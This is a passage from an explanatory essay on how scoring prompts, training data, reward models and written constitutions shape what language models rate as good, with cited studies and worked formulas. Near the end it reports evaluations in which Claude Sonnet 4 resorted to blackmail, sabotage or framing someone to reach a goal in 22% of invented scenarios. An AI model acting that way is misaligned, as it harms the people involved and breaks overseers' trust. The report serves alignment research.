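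For example, Gemma's answers averaged 787 words by default, and the examples for the "short" concept averaged 90. Gemma gave "exact" as a synonym for the trained word. Asking for an "exact" answer reduced the average to 537 words, a drop of 250 words, or 36% of the 697-word gap between the default answers and the examples.

| Concept | Trained word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
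| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, long definitions worked nearly as well as the words they defined. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed only 25% of the gap.

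Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote each long definition by turning Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word into a single instruction. Those answers often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. A reader could work out the concept from a transcript full of the word "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini did this in that case. The 83% therefore measures how much information the answers contained, and some of that information may not have come from Gemma's descriptions.

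A high score also doesn't mean that the definition is accurate. The training examples for wrong answers were supposed to contain factual or other errors, but the definition called for random words, strings of characters or incomplete sentences, and sometimes refusals. This made Gemma's answers score as even more wrong than the examples (127%), although a random string is a different failure from a confident factual error. Plug-in evaluation shows that a definition moves the measured score, so it can't reveal differences that the score doesn't capture.

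#### The "lack" case

The idea for plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment with a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as one of them. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, the researchers at first thought this was a failure. They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. A lack answer to the tiramisu question consisted mainly of three ingredients and the word "Repeat".

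The word "lack" had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on models. A reader who judged Gemma's list by plausibility would have crossed it out, which is a good reason to test explanations on the model.

The evidence doesn't establish that the synonym is "machine-only". Nobody asked people what they would write if told to give a "lack" answer, and some might well guess that it should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the result may not extend to other models. An odd word alone doesn't explain the effect, since asking for a "record" answer, another of Gemma's suggestions for the single-sentence word, left the length unchanged.

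Hewitt and colleagues did not ask a model to define machine good, though they could have trained the word, asked Gemma to describe it and checked whether the description produced answers with the same ratings. The closest they came was a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. With this word, 67% of Gemma's answers met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This test is less circular than the machine-good experiment because one model learned the word and another supplied the measure, but a probable answer isn't necessarily a good one. According to the blog post, nobody has yet worked out when self-verbalization succeeds, and a notion as broad as answer quality may be harder to describe than brevity.

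#### How much does a new word add?

These results give some support to the objection that English already has enough words. An English definition closes 83% of the gap and a trained word closes 92%, so most of what the word does can be expressed in English. This is not surprising for these seven concepts, since each began as an English instruction to the model that wrote the examples.

Park and colleagues compared the method with such instructions. They trained two words on a different model, Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to young schoolchildren. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and adding the original instruction to the prompt closed 94.8%. For the children's answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the word. Using both words at once closed only 23.4% of the gap for the children's style.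 The words outperformed LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute but adjusts 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for each word. However, Park and colleagues had not looked for the best LoRA settings, and some of the retrained model's answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

The study also found that Mistral sometimes invented words when describing the children's style, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues hypothesize that these were not names for machine concepts and that Mistral may have garbled the trained word, which their set-up allowed it to write but which it had never seen in an answer. Hewitt's team prevents the model from writing new words, so communication through them has so far gone only from people to the model.

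A trained word may still be worthwhile when nobody can write the instruction, as with machine good. The main alternative is then to put examples in the prompt. On five of the seven concepts, ten examples closed only 46% of the gap for Gemma-3-4B, but 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 86% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so a trained word may be less useful for stronger models.

New words are also less flexible than ordinary ones unless researchers train them in varied sentences. On the same five concepts, words trained with one sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, but only 75% on average when the wording changed. Training with several patterns raised that average to 96%. The machine-good word was trained with only one pattern, which is another reason to be careful with results from prompts that add "extremely not".

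### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study has a better standard for what counts as good, because AlphaZero was rewarded in training for the results of games it played against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's internal states, although it had never seen a human game. Some overlap between human and machine concepts can therefore arise without the machine imitating humans.

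The journal version of the study, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looks for concepts outside the overlap. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones and searched for a direction v in its activations such that

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

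where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations along the preferred and the worse continuation. Such a direction stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. (For plans that succeed by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose one with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

To find out which candidate concepts they could teach, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each one. They chose a version that rarely picked the same move as the final one in the relevant positions. They kept a concept only if training on it improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then filtered for novelty, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games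 than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase and never named the concepts.

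| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. On puzzles of this kind, the grandmaster improved from none of four to two of four.

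Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these counts would give a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3. The gain would probably remain significant, but by a smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and note that the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group of players trained on random positions, like the one used for the AI student, could have tested this possibility.

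The study counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so it also measures agreement with the model. But AlphaZero's preferences have been tested against the results of games. A strange-looking plan still has to win or draw, and a sceptic can play out the position. People chose the rules and the reward, but neither specifies what a good move looks like. Gemma's ratings have not been tested against a comparable outcome, and they depend on a scoring prompt and a training process that people designed. A fairer test of machine good would use tasks where researchers can judge an answer without asking Gemma, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that has to run. They could then see whether the word leads to better answers or only to answers that Gemma rates more highly.

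## How the wording of the question changes what a model calls good

Gemma's ratings in the machine-good experiment depended partly on decisions that Hewitt and colleagues made beforehand. Anyone repeating the experiment with the same model would have to make these decisions again, and a different choice could produce a different word.

| Decision | How another choice could change the result |
|---|---|
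| Instructions: 50 varied requests | Maths problems might reward different qualities from recipes |
| Answers: seven by Gemma, including refusals | Without refusals, the lowest-rated answers would be of another kind |
| Wording: how good the response is | "Helpful" or "accurate" might favour other answers |
| Criteria: overall goodness | Naming accuracy might raise the rating of justified corrections |
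| Scale: 1 to 5 | A finer scale might separate answers that all got a 4 |
| Format: a rating for each answer | Comparing two answers would force a choice between equally rated ones |
| Order: one answer at a time | In a comparison, Gemma might favour the first answer it sees |
| Role: any character Gemma is told to play | A strict examiner might penalise effusive answers |

The scale and the choice of answers probably matter most, because Gemma gives so many 4s. Suppose it rates a set of answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the 2 is a refusal. Five answers tie for the top, so the chosen one depends on how the researchers break ties. The rejected answer is the refusal, so training mainly makes the word discourage refusals. If the researchers had removed refusals first, the rejected answer would be the one rated 3. That answer might dispute the question's premise, in which case training would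 make the word discourage such disputes.

In their later paper, Hewitt and colleagues used the model's default answers as the rejected ones. Doing that here would have trained the word on the difference between Gemma's best answers and its ordinary ones, which is closer to what most people would expect a word for "good" to mean.

### Rewording the scoring prompt

Researchers call a model that rates or compares text a judge. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each item under two instructions meant to ask the same thing. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also sent each judge identical prompts twice, to measure how often it disagrees with itself. Their measure of the cost of rewording is

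ΔJSS = agreement across two wordings − agreement on the identical prompt

Llama 3 8B shows why the second term is useful. When it rated the coherence of summaries, it always gave the same rating when the same prompt was repeated. Its ratings under two different wordings matched only 67% of the time, so the wording accounts for the whole 33-point drop in agreement.

| Task | Possible answers | Average agreement lost |
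|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement correct? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

The five-point scale causes much of the loss on coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements were by only one point on the scale, but that could decide which of Gemma's answers came last.

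Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below two points as unimportant in practice. The loss clearly exceeds that threshold only for coherence and factual correctness once the analysis accounts for similarities between models from the same company. The sample contained no OpenAI models. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement, so part of the loss may come from real differences in meaning.

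These results suggest that the machine-good experiment would have been more stable with comparisons than with ratings. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger relative of the model in that experiment, gave the same verdict across wordings for 99.6% of choices between two responses, but for only 84.8% of coherence ratings. However, the benchmark included only pairs on which most human annotators agreed, and seven answers by one small model to one question will often be harder to tell apart.

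Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding by Shi and colleagues that the order of two answers biases judges most when the answers are similar in quality. An earlier version of JudgeSense always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. The current version shows every pair in both orders.

Repeating a prompt and taking the majority verdict removes some noise but not the effect of wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, with two judges. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

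### Scales, criteria and roles

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) kept the prompt fixed and changed only the scale. Five models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points, whether they allowed fractions and whether they included negative numbers. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature of the scale moved a score by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high).

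Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29–40% of texts changing category. On scales centred on zero, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although 0 was meant to be the midpoint. Goodness scores could have a similar problem, since on a scale from −2 to +2 a model might use 0 for an average answer or for one with no merit.

Jo and colleagues gave the models a rubric that divided each concept into several dimensions, but the scores depended on the scale almost exactly as much as before. A rubric could still change which answer gets the highest score, so adding criteria to Gemma's prompt might change what machine good means without making the ratings more stable.

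The figures from Jo and colleagues overstate the problem for machine good. They include the disagreement a model would show if it scored a text twice on the same scale. Some of the change in scores is also rounding, since a text that scores 0.7 on a continuous scale has to become 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale. Finally, the machine-good experiment used the ratings only to find the best and worst answers, and adding one point to every rating would not change which answers those are.

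Rankings can be much more stable than scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two open models from OpenAI score solutions to research-level maths problems using three different prompts, including a 0–7 grading scheme and a simple verdict of correct or incorrect. The rankings from different prompts had Spearman correlations above 0.9, where 1 means identical order. Averaging 64 scores for each solution removed most of the noise, and the models had a definite criterion, correctness, but neither was true when Gemma rated recipes and advice.

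Scores can also depend on how a prompt presents the criteria. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted when researchers changed the order of the rubric, the score labels or the reference answer. It recommends listing the rubric from the highest score down and, where possible, including an example of a full-mark answer. For machine good, such an example would partly defeat the purpose, because it would show Gemma what the researchers consider good.

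In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models judge 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between rating each letter and comparing the two significantly changed the apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking for reasons first and changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Asking for reasons had an especially large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Hewitt and colleagues told Gemma to discuss its thoughts before rating, and this may also have affected which answers it rated highest.

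### Do elicited preferences survive rephrasing?

Other researchers ask models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and infer a scale of values from the choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes the best-known case that these values are stable. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes in much the same order in seven languages, and also when the researchers added typing errors or changed the punctuation.

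Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around the question instead. Their five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers counted how often each kind of change altered its choices significantly:

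| Change | Significant tests |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature, which controls randomness | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Paraphrasing the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Task around the question | 22 of 60 (37%) |

The 5% for temperature is what chance would produce, and paraphrasing had at most a small effect. These results agree with *Utility Engineering*, but they also show that stability under paraphrase is weak evidence of stability across tasks.

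The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, money and nuclear war. The overall order barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the exchange rate between two outcomes typically varied by a factor of 2.47. That factor is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of five estimates, so random error would push it above 1 even if the true rate had stayed the same. The order of very different outcomes is the most trustworthy result. By analogy, we should expect Gemma to rank a full recipe above a refusal under most prompts, but not to rank two full recipes consistently.

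Forcing a choice can also create a preference. When GPT-4o had to favour the lives of people in one country over those in another, Khan and colleagues found that it valued them unequally, much as *Utility Engineering* had. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This shows that the ranking depended on the available answers. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since it may have learned to avoid ranking lives openly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, and they did so for 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. Researchers who want pairs for training a word should therefore allow ties and leave out the tied pairs.

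### Comparing the rankings

A researcher can check how far machine good depends on the scoring prompt in four steps:

1. Write several scoring prompts that ask for the same judgement in different words. Have someone else confirm that they are equivalent before anyone sees the scores.
2. Score the same answers with every prompt, and repeat each prompt several times.
3. Compare the rankings between prompts, and between repeats of one prompt.
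4. Find the pairs of answers that every prompt puts in the same order, and test whether those pairs predict the model's choices in a new format.

In an invented example, two prompts each rank ten answers, with no ties. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If the prompts disagree about the order of 9 pairs, the flip rate is 9 / 45 = 20%. Kendall's tau subtracts the pairs in disagreement from the pairs in agreement:

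τ = (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6

A tau of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Two unrelated rankings would average 0.

The same tau can have very different consequences for machine good. Suppose the first prompt ranks the answers A B C D E F G H I J, from best to worst.

| Second prompt's ranking | Pairs flipped | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A E D C B H G F I J | 9 | A, as before | J, as before |
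| J A B C D E F G H I | 9 | J | I |

In the first row, the prompts disagree only about the middle answers, so the word would be trained on exactly the same pair. In the second, the answer rejected under the first prompt becomes the one to imitate. The researcher should therefore report both tau and how often the prompts agree on the best and worst answers.

Repeating a prompt shows how much of the flip rate is noise. If running the first prompt twice flips 4 of the 45 pairs, rewording adds about 5 more. Subtracting the noise this way becomes misleading when the judge is very noisy, because agreement is already low and rewording has less room to reduce it. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. In the example, agreement is 41 out of 45, or 91%, just above that threshold.

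For the last step, the researcher could show Gemma each of the 36 stable pairs in both orders and ask which answer it would send to a user. Those pairs are likely to be the easy ones, so a good result might only mean that Gemma picks answers over refusals. Comparing the result with a simple rule, such as "choose the answer that isn't a refusal, or the longer one if neither is", would show whether the ranking predicts anything more.

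The new format should differ substantially from the old one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. Yet the paper reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. Machine good is supposed to affect Gemma's long answers, so the researcher should also train a separate word on each prompt's ratings and score the resulting answers with the other prompts.

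### What a disagreement means

Two scoring prompts can disagree for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

The disagreement may be noise. If so, repeating one prompt will produce about as many flips as changing the wording, and averaging over more repeats will make both kinds of flip rarer.

Different prompts may ask different questions, so a model that rates an answer as helpful but inaccurate has not contradicted itself. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typing errors, line breaks and synonyms as small changes that a reliable judge should ignore, but says that reordering the rubric or changing the framing in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own tests. The boundary isn't always clear, since replacing "good" with "useful" is a synonym swap that might change the question. The change is easier to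 see in the withdrawn version of JudgeSense, where one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" and made every judge seem less consistent than it was.

Finally, the model's standard may itself depend on context. A difference between contexts is evidence for this if it persists over many repeats, goes in a consistent direction and appears when the question is unchanged. The country rankings of Trhlik and colleagues fit this description. All five models ranked countries of the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script, and lower when the prompt mentioned no task. A prompt with no stated task is therefore one more context, and its results need not be an average of the others. Averaging over contexts would hide this dependence, so researchers should report machine good separately for each one.

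Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. The difference matters little for predicting answers, but anyone claiming to have found the model's own notion of good needs to know which changed, because a guess about what the user expects represents the user's standard rather than the model's.

### People's judgements shift too

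One objection is that people's answers also depend on wording, and we don't conclude that people have no standards. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people answered on a scale numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5, with the same words at each end. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, apparently because they took the low end to mean the opposite of the quality and not just its absence. The language models also gave high toxicity scores more often on scales with negative numbers.

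Sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a model has no standard, and we shouldn't assume that models are much worse than people in this respect. Khan and colleagues found that changing the order or format of survey options often moved models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human responses (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). But this compares the effect of format on models with cultural differences between people. A fair comparison would give people and models the same reworded questions.

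People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, but survey researchers test several versions of a question and can compare the answers with what people do. Hewitt and colleagues used only one scoring prompt. Until someone shows that Gemma rates the same answers highly with other prompts, their result describes only what Gemma rates highly when given that prompt.

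## How training choices shape what a model calls good

Suppose a researcher repeats Hewitt and colleagues' machine-good experiment with the same scoring prompt and answers, but has a different model rate the answers. If the two models differ only in their training, any consistent difference in their ratings comes from the training.

People make choices at every stage of that training, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Most pretraining text comes from people who wrote on the internet, many of them unaware that models learn from it. Developers design the filters that decide which text is good enough to keep. Annotators compare answers to provide the "human preferences" used in training, but a project manager or client often decides which values they should apply.

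### Example answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the opinions of four models through this stage. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92% agreement.

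The choice of training examples made a large difference to the model's answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

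The two datasets show the same leanings as the models trained on them. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 72.3% of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. They think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who uses WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions may therefore also pass on an older model's tendencies.

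These results are about what models write. A model that has learned to stay neutral may also rate neutral answers highly, but Bhatia and colleagues did not test that.

### From raters' choices to a reward

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain that developers write guidelines about aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which crowd workers then interpret. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a number. Its training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

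P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give 50%. From the share p of raters who prefer A, we can calculate the reward gap as ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about a pair of answers.

| Raters | Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 |
| Group 2 | 30% | ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85 |
| Both together | 60% | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 |

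A reward model trained on the pooled data learns a gap of 0.41, which describes neither group and is lower than the average of their two gaps, 0.67. It would learn the same gap if everyone slightly preferred A, so the gap doesn't show that the groups disagree.

The result also depends on whom the developer recruits. If group 1 made up only a third of the raters, the pooled share would be 50% and the gap would be zero. If it made up less than a third, the reward model would learn to score B higher, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

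The question that raters answer may also affect what a model calls good. Developers normally ask which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues found that reward models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones when prompted for the best thing ever, and that this pattern tended to reverse when they were prompted for the worst thing ever. They suggest that asking raters only for the better response could make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, which matters if the aim is to prevent harm. They did not test this by training reward models on raters' choices of the worse response.

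### How the starting model survives

Developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because a model that pursues reward alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

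π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term measures how far π is from π*. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π*, the starting model's distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

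With only two possible answers, this means multiplying the starting odds of A by e^(gap/β). For the pooled gap of 0.41, a few cases show how much depends on the other two choices:

| Starting model's probability of A | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

When the penalty is strong (β = 1), the two models still mostly disagree, even though they were trained with the same reward. When it is weak, both nearly always choose A, although raters favored it only 60–40. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

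Real training only approximates this optimum. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained models to prefer one side or the other with three common methods. With PPO, which uses a separate reward model and the penalty above, Llama-3-3B's support on immigration changed by 0 points when the supportive answers were preferred and fell by 2 when the opposing answers were. A weaker penalty allowed more change. When the supportive answers were preferred, support rose by 53 points with DPO, which learns from the pairs directly, and by 15 with SimPO. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum if their data and penalty are the same, so either at least one of these runs was far from it or their effective penalties differed.

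Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that ordinary preference data hardly changes the opinions a model has learned from example answers, which seems too strong given their own figures. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than the 15-point rise on immigration that they attribute to Alpaca.

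### Reward models that disagree

A reward model is a language model with further training, so it may keep some of what it learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared ten leading open reward models by having each one score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

One developer trained two reward models, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest to violent words and slurs. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and many of its lowest-ranked answers were fragments of computer code.

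This comparison alone is weak evidence about pretraining. Once the analysis included each model's place on a leaderboard, the starting model had only a marginal effect on how similar two rankings were. A sample of ten reward models from a few developers is too small to separate such factors.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained one reward model from Gemma 2 2B and another from Llama 3.2 3B, using the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings. They compared how each ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama-based model ranked achievement higher and the Gemma-based model ranked relationships higher. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but never closed.

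With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. But reward models starting from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

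The same leanings appear in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues measured them by rearranging the formula for the optimum:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

For any two models, this gives the reward that would turn one into the other. (Christian and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) They calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to say, so that junk answers wouldn't dominate. "Freedom" got the highest score, and "Love" got the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. These comparisons used post-trained versions, but the purely pretrained versions of the two small models showed the same difference between achievement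 and relationships.

The evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's scores is therefore good, at least for one-word answers to very broad questions. The effect on ratings of a recipe could be much smaller, since people who disagree about whether love matters more than freedom may still agree about whether a recipe is good.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down principles and have a language model apply them in place of human raters. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The model first revises its own answers using the principles and learns from the revisions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how the principles then become preference data. For each pair of answers, the system picks a principle at random and asks a feedback model, as a multiple-choice question, which answer fits it better. It converts the log probabilities of "A" and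 "B" into a label. For example, −0.5 and −1.5 become a 73% preference for A. The feedback model's sensitivity to wording can therefore affect the labels before reward training begins. In the original method, these labels covered only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

Principles can work even when they are vague. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, by Kundu and colleagues, compared a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained on the general principle detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback, though specific principles gave more control over particular behaviours. Since such a short principle gives almost no guidance on individual cases, most of the detail must have come from the model's earlier training.

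In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the principles change. They wrote eleven constitutions of about ten sentences, each describing a character such as "loving", "sarcastic" or "sycophantic". For each constitution, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character. The researchers trained three smaller models to prefer these answers to their own, then trained each model further on text it had written about itself and in conversation with itself.

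To measure the effect, the team repeatedly let each model choose which of two traits to display, and a judge identified the choice from the answer. Two constitutions with similar aims had noticeably different results. The one about human flourishing made Llama 3.1 8B emphasize ethics more and flatter less than the "loving" one, which made it gentler. The models also became much more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

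This convergence seems to conflict with the finding that reward models kept their differences, but some of it may reflect the teacher's habits rather than the principles. All three models learned from the same principles and from the answers of the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge.

Changing the principles a model is given won't affect every aspect of its answers equally. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models' handling of medical dilemmas under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most. Scores for acting in the patient's interest barely changed, because they were already near the maximum.

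#### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new set of principles for its Claude models. It describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and states that its content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list. The constitution credits "several Claude models" among its authors, so even these principles did not come only from people.

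Independent evidence shows that the text was part of the training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values before Anthropic had published it. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. This shows that Claude had memorised the text, but not that it judges answers by it. Anthropic's researchers warn that a model may learn to recite the constitution without adopting it.

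The same researchers provide better evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on invented situations in which it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. In a more successful dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% when the answers were not rewritten.

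Anthropic ran these tests on its own model. They show that rewriting the answers mattered, but they compare rewriting only with no rewriting. To learn how much the effect depends on this particular constitution, the researchers would also have to rewrite the answers to fit a different one.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on pretraining in situations that its later training doesn't cover. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

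Principles may also conflict or leave a case open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Model families systematically prioritized different values, although their developers had similar aims. Where the models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. When two principles support different answers, something else in the model's training has to determine which one it gives.

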